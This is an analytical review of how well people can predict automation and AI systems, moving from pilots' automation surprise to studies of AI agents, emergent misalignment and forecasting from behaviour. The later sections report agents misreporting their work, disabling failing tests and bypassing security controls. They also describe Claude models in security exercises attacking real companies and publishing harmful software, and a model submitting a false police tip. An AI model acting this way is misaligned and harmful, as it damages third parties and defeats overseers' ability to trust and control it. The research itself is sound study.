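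De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compared the two accounts using a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands. They reasoned that if pilots had been too trusting, a surprise should reduce their trust considerably. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed, and only 9% reported a change in the upper half of the scale. They also expected complacent pilots to learn of the problem from an alarm or a colleague, but 89% had noticed it themselves.

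They take both results as support for the distributed account. But the typical pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month and had about three surprises a year, or about one per hundred flights. One more surprise is little evidence against a system with that record, so a pilot who had been complacent could also reasonably keep trusting it. The question about discovery also favored surprises that pilots had noticed themselves, since it was about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and a pilot who never noticed a mode change couldn't report it.

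Pilots named a system malfunction as one of the causes in 63% of cases. De Boer and Dekker think most of these systems were working as designed and the pilots had misunderstood them, because aircraft systems have to pass strict certification and rarely malfunction. This is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation of the pilots' answers. If it is correct, many pilots blamed a fault when their own expectation was wrong, and would have had no reason to revise their mental model afterward.

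De Boer and Dekker also report that too much trust made up only 12% of the causes, compared with 19% for a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. But the percentages seem to have different bases, since the 12% is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots named and the 19% appears to be a share of the 180 events. Measured against events, too much trust comes to 21%, so pilots blamed it about as often as a lack of knowledge. The survey therefore supports the distributed account less strongly than De Boer and Dekker claim. A pilot can also have both problems, since one who wrongly thinks she understands a mode has less reason to watch it.

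### More automation and harder failures

Surprises may also depend on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does in place of the person, from gathering information to acting. An assistant that highlights unusual clauses in a contract automates less of a purchasing manager's work than one that recommends whether to sign, and one that signs for her automates even more.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with a colleague in 2014. The meta-analysis found that people with more automation performed better and had less work than people with less automation while the system functioned, but performed worse when it failed. The researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

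The meta-analysis measured these effects with a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always improves as automation increases and −1 if it always gets worse. The average was 0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown (nine experiments). The trade-off was steeper in experiments where the system went from analyzing information to choosing an action, with averages of 0.68 and −0.90, although the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments.

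Someone who takes over from a machine after a breakdown may struggle because she is out of practice or has lost track of the task, so poor performance does not necessarily mean she predicted the machine badly. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, is closer to prediction. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found that it declined with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

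In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of this evidence comes from students doing simple laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Two of these used military personnel on tasks that did not fully match their expertise, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation made no measurable difference to the controllers. It improved the pilots' routine performance, but the meta-analysis had no results for the same pilots after a breakdown.

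In an experiment reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear power plant crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator with different amounts of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and performance during failures did not change measurably.

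Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Human Factors* that the experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed, while the automated system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. A working system should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the lack of harm is unsurprising. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were at that moment. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect an effect. The operators' own ratings of how far the automation had left them out of the loop followed the predicted trend.

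The point about the valve is convincing. The nuclear experiment doesn't show that professionals cope well when their automation fails. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that hardly any evidence shows that they cope badly, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, causing confusion about which failures can test a theory of this kind. The automation surprise in the altitude example illustrates the problem, because the autopilot did what its designers intended and an experiment in which it breaks down would not reproduce the pilot's mistake. Similarly, an AI assistant that summarizes a contract fluently but leaves out a clause has not stopped working, and no alarm prompts the manager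 to take over.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Pilots can also know what to do in an emergency but fail to recognize when to do it. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had practiced them in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

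*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes how pilots responded to three emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. Pilots responded more slowly to the surprising versions and carried out the procedures less accurately. The review suggests that surprise itself, or the physical reaction of being startled, may account for the worse performance. If so, the pilots might have recognized the unfamiliar versions if someone had warned them that an emergency was coming.

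Casner and his colleagues tested how pilots respond to emergencies, not how well they predict an autopilot, but their result helps explain why good performance on practiced cases can be misleading. Pilots normally know which emergency is coming in a drill and when, so they can pass without learning to identify it. Geven says people have to learn this skill separately, and Casner recommends varying the drills and sometimes surprising pilots. The people who priced apartments with a model's help had a similar difficulty, since they corrected its mistake better when a message pointed out the strange layout.

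### Systems without a list of modes

The conditions that Woods and Sarter describe also occur when people use AI systems that are trained rather than programmed with rules. An assistant working on a long task takes many steps without new instructions, its user has an incomplete idea of how it behaves, and its final answer may show little of what it did along the way. Like pilots, users can also fail to notice gaps in their knowledge because they keep to requests that have worked before.

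But an autopilot has a limited number of modes, and its designers know the rules for moving between them. Mauro and colleagues could grade pilots' explanations because each event had a known cause, and an airline that finds a common misunderstanding can correct it in the next training course. Nobody can give the purchasing manager a similar list of modes and rules for a language model, because its developers did not write its behavior as a set of rules. They often can't say in advance which contracts it will misread.

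Some settings in AI products resemble modes, such as whether the system searches the web or reasons at length before it answers. Some can change without a command, as when OpenAI reroutes emotionally sensitive conversations. A clear notice could prevent that kind of surprise, much as a better display could in a cockpit. It would not help with jagged performance within a single setting.

Mauro and colleagues recommend that pilots learn what each mode controls, which data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. The manager could ask similar questions about her assistant. She can find out which files it can open and whether it can send email, because ordinary software settings determine both. But she can't look up whether it will point out that an appendix is missing from the contract or review the rest as if nothing were wrong. She would have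 to try it several times to find out.

The two jobs also differ in how quickly mistakes are discovered. A pilot can see within seconds that the aircraft hasn't leveled off, but may have almost no time to correct the error. The manager can reread a contract for as long as she likes before she signs it, so slow reactions matter much less for her. But if she misses a mistake, she may not discover it until years later.

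## Predicting AI agents and newly trained models

Suppose the purchasing manager stops asking her assistant about the contract and tells it to renew it for another year. The assistant can now open her files, search the web and send email, which makes it an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps on a user's behalf. She still has to predict whether the renewal will go through, but also what the agent will do along the way, such as whether it will show her its email to the supplier before sending it, or accept a higher price to meet the deadline.

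Unlike an autopilot, which has fixed modes, an agent can use its tools in any order and on anything they reach. Long tasks are also harder to predict in full. If a user has a 95% chance of predicting each step, and her errors are independent, she has only a 36% chance of predicting all 20 steps of a task (0.95²⁰). Most of her errors won't matter, such as being wrong about which file the agent opens first. She needs to predict the few steps she would want to stop. An estimate of the agent's chance of success doesn't help with that, even if it comes from the agent and isn't overconfident.

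### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected cases in which an agent handled a task differently from how its user expected, which they call delegation failures. They left out cases where the agent wasn't capable enough, such as when it can't fix a bug. An agent that fixes the bug but also rewrites files it had no reason to touch would count.

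The researchers gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They worked out categories by hand and with the help of a language model, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 search all the posts for failures. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories and seven groups.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example from a user's account |
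| --- | --- | --- |
| Wasting time or money, or stopping too soon | 29.0% | Processed 50 items one by one with a language model when a simple lookup would have worked |
| Departing from instructions or a plan | 26.8% | Did something else after the user approved its plan |
| Misreporting its work, tools or sources | 17.3% | Reported updating 15 files but had missed one |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Rewrote a text when the user wanted only advice |
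| Flattery, overconfidence and similar behavior | 6.8% | Gave wrong answers with confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Passing a check without doing the task | 1.9% | Marked failing software tests so that they would not run |

The most common single category was continuing without making progress, at 15.4%, followed by ignoring an explicit instruction, at 13.0%. Over the 18 months, the share of reports about departures from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about wasted resources and early stopping rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and people responded by giving them bigger tasks. Some of the rise follows automatically from the fall, because the shares must add up to 100%.

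These percentages are shares of complaints, so the manager can't use them to estimate how likely her agent is to do any of these things. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and most of these communities discuss programming. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.1 found about two-thirds of the failures, but they checked this mostly on posts it had already flagged, so the true share could be much lower.

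To learn how common the failures are, the researchers surveyed 73 people who use agents heavily. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had not met their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios illustrating five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. For every category, at least one person said they had. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it in answer to the first question.

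How often people recalled a type of failure was not measurably related to how many had experienced it, and neither was how often it came up on Reddit. A user predicting what might go wrong has to rely on memory, so she will probably think of a few striking cases and leave out some that have happened to her often.

Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Only 5 of 17 said that one of their agents had bypassed a security control, but this can happen without the user finding out. People can't learn to predict failures they don't notice, so experience may teach them the least about an agent's most dangerous actions.

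The survey came closest to testing prediction when it asked participants whether each failure was plausible. In 64 of 365 ratings (18%), participants called the failure implausible, although the researchers had based every scenario on real users' reports. Some may have meant only that the failure was unlikely with their own tools and tasks.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to keep delegating. Mittal and colleagues compare this to people's known tendency to give more weight to risks they have read about than to risks they have experienced. But they recruited only frequent users of agents, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure would not have been included. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the figures for single categories are also rough.

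### Regretting an action that went well

A user who says they expect an agent to ask before it sends an email may be predicting that it will ask or expressing a view that it should. Reports of unmet expectations mix these two meanings.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students all knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5, including one for how well they had understood what the agent would do before it acted.

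| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first | Understood beforehand what it would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.00 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.20 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.75 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.70 |

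All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking them first, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it and still thought it should have waited for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret and distinguish it from automation surprise because the students understood what the agent had done. The students accepted that the agent had acted competently, but wished they had been able to approve the email.

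Delegation regret therefore doesn't require a wrong prediction. A student could have foreseen that the agent would send the email and still have wanted it to ask first. Students rated the email task lowest for knowing beforehand what the agent would do, but the differences between tasks on that question could be due to chance.

The schedule task offers clearer evidence of failed prediction. The agent saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find the file. Before the session, 15 of the 20 had listed security and unintended actions among their concerns, but knowing that the agent might do something they hadn't asked for didn't help them predict this particular action.

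The researchers think students withdrew their trust because an email reaches another person and can't be taken back. Students were comfortable with the assignment check, which the researchers had designed as the task with the highest stakes. However, the agent only told them which file to submit and didn't submit it, so the comparison is between an action and advice. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect weaker work. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, using a version of the agent that sends email without approval, and the ratings are self-reported. The study can show that this kind of regret exists, but a sample of twenty students from one university is too limited to estimate how common it is.

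Neither study asked anyone to forecast an agent's next step. Researchers could pause an agent before each step that affects other people or can't be undone, and ask its user to predict that step. Doing this on familiar and unfamiliar tasks would give an error rate for each kind of task.

### What experts expected from training

People who train models know much more about them than users do, but they still have to predict how fine-tuning, or further training on a set of examples, will affect a model's behavior in situations that the examples don't cover.

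The 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, reported a result that surprised many of them. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers asked whom it would invite to dinner, it might name the architects of the Holocaust. It gave malicious answers 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on questions chosen because they often produced such answers. The original GPT-4o almost never did so in thousands of answers.

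Before releasing the result, the team surveyed AI and safety researchers about what they expected. Evans told Filan (2025), in *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, that people "really did not predict this kind of thing." The follow-up study *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also reports that the survey showed the result was highly unexpected. Neither account gives the number of respondents or the probability they gave the result, so the survey can't be scored like the forecasts of ChatGPT's mathematics.

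The team hadn't predicted the result either. Evans told Filan that they found it by accident while testing whether models could describe their own behavior, and that he first suspected the fine-tuning had broken the model. Unlike most stories about surprising AI, the survey recorded what researchers expected before they knew the result. But a team is most likely to run such a survey when it already finds a result striking. The survey shows that experts can miss a large effect of training, but a fair estimate of how often they do would require results chosen regardless of how surprising they were.

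Evans has since suggested that training a model to write insecure code can make its whole character more malicious, because a malicious model is more likely to write such code. Once the model always writes insecure code, training no longer pushes it to become more malicious, which could explain why the bad answers were only occasional. The explanation fits later findings, such as that harmful medical advice in the training data has a similar effect. But Evans already knew those findings when he gave the explanation, so they don't test whether it helps people predict future surprising results.

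### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned this problem into a test with thousands of scored questions. Each question names a model, a set of training examples and a type of bad behavior, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on those examples will make the behavior clearly more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless training causes in that model. The researchers measured each behavior with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer.

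A forecaster sees a definition of the behavior with ten sample questions, some of the training examples, and a description of the model that includes how often it already misbehaves. When the researchers simply asked leading language models for the probability that the behavior would increase, the models did little better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given one case where the behavior increased and one where it didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the first 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that forecast the effects of their own training scored 45%.

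The researchers got better results by splitting the work into steps. One language model inspected the training examples and wrote a report on any bad patterns. A language model then used the report to score how strongly the examples pushed toward the behavior in question and how broadly they pushed toward bad behavior in general. A simple statistical formula combined those two scores with how often training had increased that behavior in earlier cases and how often the model being trained had shown it beforehand.

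This forecaster ranked such pairs correctly 80% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.134. The behavior increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would have scored about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). The forecaster's error was a little over a fifth lower than that. When the researchers gave the same four numbers to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and let it choose the probability, it ranked cases almost as well, at 79%, but its probabilities were less accurate. Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%.

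In the test cases, models the forecaster had not seen were trained on examples it had not seen. These were the five most capable of the 17 models in the study, so the forecaster had to apply what it had learned from weaker models to stronger ones. The new examples may still have resembled the old ones, because the researchers used similar methods to write them or to mix bad examples into existing data. Every set of examples was also small, and even the strongest models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are well behind today's best.

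All 16 types of bad behavior that the forecaster had to predict appeared in its training, and one of its four inputs was how often each had increased before. Chen and colleagues leave new behaviors to future work and suggest hiding some of the 16 during training to see whether the forecaster can still warn about them. Until someone tests this, the 80% figure applies only to problems that people already know to look for. Experts faced a harder task with emergent misalignment in 2025, because they had no earlier cases for estimating a base rate.

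Accurate forecasts of a model's multiple-choice answers may also fail to predict how it behaves in conversation. The researchers used the forecaster to remove suspicious examples from a real set of training conversations, then trained four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered set added less misalignment than training on the full set. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

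Someone with access to a model's internal workings may also be able to forecast its behavior from its activations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. Chen and colleagues compared only machine forecasters, so it remains unknown how well human experts would do on the same questions.

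### When a simulation turned out to be real

Developers also test models before release to find out how they will behave in use. In 2026 Anthropic reported several cases in which its Claude models did things testers had not expected.

Four of these incidents happened in security exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The testers believed, and told each model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the internet open. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model also broke into other people's systems.

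The testers were therefore wrong about both the setup and what the models would do in it. In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic mainly blamed the setup, saying that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because the testers had told it that everything was simulated. In September, after closer study, Anthropic revised this explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

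Part of the evidence for the change came from showing Mythos 5 the results of its own actions one at a time, without the rest of the history. It judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly recognized signs of a real system after only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes, much like the tests in which people predict a model's answer to an altered question. In replays from one point, adding signs that the internet was real raised how often Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs, so anyone who expected it to stop after writing this would often have been wrong. It abandoned that route when a message explicitly stated that the system was live on the public internet.

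Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was a real company, so the researchers correctly expected that more evidence of this would make no difference. The model went on to interact with the company's website in about 69% of unchanged replays and 67% of replays with the extra evidence. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the site prohibited access, and to zero when the testers prohibited it directly.

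Even a correct prediction could stop holding within a few turns. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A user who saw an agent obey a warning could easily expect it to keep obeying for the rest of the task. These figures come from replays that started in the middle of a run, often after the model had already done something harmful, so they may not apply to runs that start fresh.

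Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release did not anticipate the incidents. The company had seen milder forms of both problems, but had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. It is hard to infer rates in real use from these results because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the newer models did harm only when they had written that the situation was simulated, which was true in this test.

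In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, this time on ordinary websites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), testers had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model submitted a made-up tip that it had seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

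The testers had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not forbidden it to fill in forms. Nobody could have predicted this particular tip. But even without knowing anything special about Claude, the testers could have predicted that a model allowed to use forms while carrying out tasks on enough random pages would very probably submit some that it shouldn't.

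### Incidents and error rates

Incidents like these are reported because they surprised somebody, so a collection of them can't show how often developers predict their models correctly. The testers also don't appear to have written down forecasts beforehand, so readers have to infer their expectations from the setup of the exercises.

Even when uneventful cases are counted, a forecaster can get a nearly perfect Brier score without understanding when Claude is dangerous. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work, and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs. Someone who had predicted "no serious incident" for every transcript would have been wrong seven times, assuming the search missed nothing.

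In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack a real company. A more useful error rate would cover only runs in which a model had open internet access, believed or had been told that it didn't, and couldn't finish the task by permitted means. Harmful behavior may be fairly common under those conditions. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs of one exercise, and the model mistook the same real company for its target in all four.

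A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. The internal research model stopped its attack once it realized that its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model continued the attack in most of the replays. A tester who had seen only the original run would have predicted the wrong outcome for most of them.

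## What past behavior can establish about a new setting

More runs would have shown that tester that the research model usually continued its attack. But even an unlimited record covers only the conditions in which it was made. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches on its output, which makes the room colder. Someone who had watched the thermostat for years while it was connected to a heater could describe it either as keeping the room at 20°C or as switching on its output below 20°C. Both descriptions predict the same behavior until someone changes the wiring.

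Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can prove in such cases without looking inside the system. Their observer has unlimited data and doesn't make the generalization errors that people make. A user with the same record can't prove anything that this observer can't.

### Two models that fit the same record

A causal model lists the things that matter in a situation, with a rule for how each one depends on the others and on hidden factors. Unlike a table of correlations, it also gives the result of an intervention, which means stepping in to change something. Levine's example is smoke and fire. Someone who sees smoke should expect a fire, but running a smoke machine doesn't start one. In a causal model, the machine replaces the rule for smoke and leaves the rule for fire unchanged.

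Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI system acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings (a world model) and chooses the action the model favors. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients' blood pressure is at one of two levels, and patients also differ in ways nobody has measured, such as fitness. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the higher level.

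The table shows two world models the AI might have. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works without the drug | What works with the drug, Model 1 | What works with the drug, Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Higher | B | B | B |
| 2 | Lower | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Lower | A | B | A |
| 4 | Higher | A and B | A and B | A and B |
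| 5 | Lower | Neither | B | A |
| Success rate of A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate of B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Without the drug, the two models agree about every patient, and an AI with either model would choose B. With the drug, an AI with Model 1 would still choose B, while one with Model 2 would switch to A. No amount of data from patients without the drug could show which model the AI has.

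Li, Kaufmann and colleagues produced the same situation in real systems in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained 270 small neural networks to judge whether strings of parentheses were properly nested. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. All 270 were at least 99% accurate on new strings of these kinds.

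The researchers then tested the networks on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "())(". Sixty-six networks accepted every such string, as a rule that only counts parentheses would, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 based their answers only on the first symbol. That rule would have failed on many of the familiar strings, so an observer who considered only rules that fit the record would have missed it.

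### Ruling actions out

An observer who can't tell which action a system will take may still be able to rule some out. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can prove that it won't take at least one of the available actions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two possible actions, but not when there are more. Suppose an agent renewing a contract can accept a higher price, refuse it or ask the purchasing manager. Proof that the agent won't accept makes it weakly predictable, and that may be enough for the manager, even though it doesn't show whether the agent will refuse or ask her.

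In the medical example, 40% of patients already have the higher blood pressure, so the drug changes nothing for them. B works for all of them and A for half. For the other 60%, the record doesn't show what happens with the drug, and each treatment might work for all of them or none. B's success rate with the drug could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and A's anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The AI might expect B to do as much as 40 points worse than A or as much as 80 points better.

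Call the share of past cases that already had the new condition *p*, and the success rates in those cases *s*_A and *s*_B. The observer can rule out A if B's worst possible result is better than A's best:

*p* · *s*_B > *p* · *s*_A + (1 − *p*)

With the example's success rates of 100% and 50%, this requires *p* to be above two-thirds. If 70% of patients already had the higher blood pressure, B would succeed at least 70% of the time and A at most 65%, so the observer could be certain that the AI would choose B.

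Even if B always worked under the new condition and A never did, *p* would have to be above one-half. An observer can therefore rule out an action from the record alone only if the new condition was present in most past cases. If the condition never occurred, the observer can't rule out any action.

The full theorem also covers an AI that sees something about each case before it acts, such as the patient's age. Let *a* be the share of past cases with both that age and the new condition, and measure *s* in those cases only. The shares need subscripts because an action can affect how common a condition is. The observer can rule out A in favor of B exactly when

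*a*_B · *s*_B / (*a*_B + 1 − *p*_B) > (*a*_A · *s*_A + 1 − *p*_A) / (*a*_A + 1 − *p*_A)

If no alternative to A meets this condition, A is the best choice under some world model that fits the whole record. The condition is usually harder to meet for one age group than for all patients together, because *a* gets smaller while the unknown share, 1 − *p*, stays the same.

### What the proof assumes

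Most of the assumptions make the observer's task easier. The AI always chooses the action its world model rates best, and the observer can measure what the AI is trying to achieve. The AI is also "grounded," meaning that its model is right about the effects of every action in the familiar setting. The record has to include every action, since an AI that always chose B would leave no data about A.

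Relaxing these assumptions makes the AI less predictable. Bellot and colleagues calculated the effect in the medical example:

| Assumption | Most that B could trail A | Most that A could trail B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI is grounded and its goal is known | 40 points | 80 points |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 10 points | 55 points | 88 points |
| When a treatment works by the observer's measure, it has at least a 90% chance of working by the AI's own | 64 points | 82 points |
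| Nothing links the AI's goal to the observer's measure | 100 points | 100 points |

The observer and the AI also have to know exactly what has changed. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, no record, however long, can rule out any action. Partial information helps a little. For example, if the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients are known to have the higher blood pressure, the observer can prove that B won't trail A by more than 55 points among those patients, but still can't rule out either treatment.

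Background knowledge can help much more. If the observer and the AI both knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, the patients who already had the higher level would be representative of everyone taking the drug. B worked for all of those patients and A for half, so the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that weaker knowledge of this kind also narrows the range.

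Model 1 and Model 2 have equal standing under the theorem, although a doctor might find one far more plausible than the other. The theorem limits what an observer can prove, but a forecaster who accepts some errors may still do well by assuming that new cases resemble old ones.

### Forecasting coding agents from their parts

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested such forecasts in November on AI agents that write software. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts and lets it retry. The study used item response theory, which, like Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model, comes from school testing. For an agent of ability θ and a task of difficulty *b*, the chance of success is

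1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

An agent has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The difficulties come from the agents' results rather than from what people find hard. Bulut divided each agent's ability into a part for the model, a part for the scaffold and a remainder specific to that combination of model and scaffold.

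The data were 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Bulut fitted the statistical model to four-fifths of the runs and predicted the success rates of the rest, repeating this until every run had a prediction. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| What the earlier runs included | Runs predicted | Item response model | Average of the same model's other runs | Average of all runs |
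| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same model and scaffold together | 24 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Both, but never together | 36 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 19.3 |
| Only one of them | 83 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 16.1 |
| Neither | 23 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

With neither part in the record, Bulut could only predict the average. The error was 11.7 points, close to the 11.2 for agents with one known part, but these 23 runs happened to be closer to average. Knowing both parts separately reduced the error by 11.9 points compared with guessing the average, and knowing one reduced it by 4.9. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done in a computer terminal, the error rose more clearly, from 4.1 points with both parts known to 10.9 with one and 19.6 with neither, although the last group had only eight runs.

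These forecasts depended mostly on base rates. When both parts were known, averaging the same language model's other runs worked as well as the item response model. The item response model also ranked the tasks from easy to hard in the same order for every agent, so it couldn't predict failures specific to one agent.

It was overconfident about agents whose exact pair was already in the record. Its 95% ranges contained their measured ability only 58% of the time, compared with 94% for agents whose parts had appeared only separately. Bulut attributes this partly to differences between agents recorded under the same names, such as a newer version of the scaffold or more attempts per task.

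All these agents attempted tasks that other agents had already tried. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) also made forecasts for new tasks. They had a language model rate each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it needed, then estimated its difficulty from the ratings. They measured how often the forecasts ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

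For new combinations of known models and scaffolds on known tasks, the figure was 92% to 93%. For new tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, it fell to 74% when the record included other tasks from that set and 70% when it included none. On GSO, a set of problems about making software faster, the corresponding figures were 78% and 74%. The forecasts were therefore much worse for new tasks than for new combinations of known models and scaffolds. The ratings also drew on each task's reference solution and grading tests, which someone giving an agent a new job would rarely have.

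### Testing under changed conditions

The most direct extra evidence comes from watching the system in the new setting. A trial with patients taking the second drug would show which treatment the AI chooses. If a setting changes in several ways, testing one change at a time can also help. Suppose two conditions each hold for 70% of patients, independently, so both hold for 49%. If the success rates are 100% and 50% where both hold, the record isn't enough to rule out A. Testing the AI with the first condition fixed for everyone raises the share with both to 70%, which is enough to rule out A. This assumes that the AI is right about the effects of its actions in the test too.

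A few tests of a new agent can be more informative than a long record of other systems. Bulut simulated short tests, matching each task's difficulty to the agent's estimated ability. Twenty-five tasks chosen this way predicted the agent's success rate on all 500 with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.8 points for 25 random tasks. The method requires difficulty estimates from earlier agents and assumes that roughly the same tasks are hard for the new agent.

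With enough tests, an observer could in principle recover the system's whole world model. Levine describes a proof by Richens and Everitt that uses the points where an agent switches choices. Suppose treatment A cures patients with a certain gene and no others, and testers raise the share of patients who have it. If the agent switches from B to A when the share passes 30%, it must expect B to cure 30% of patients. Testers can recover the rest of its model by repeating this for other variables.

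The proof requires an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every change the testers make and knows which change they have made. The agent's choice must also not affect the conditions that determine the result. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to agents with goals that take many steps. According to Levine, the error in the recovered model shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes goals four times as long. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) warns that if the agent isn't competent at those goals, the recovered model may explain the agent's behavior and still be wrong about how the world works.

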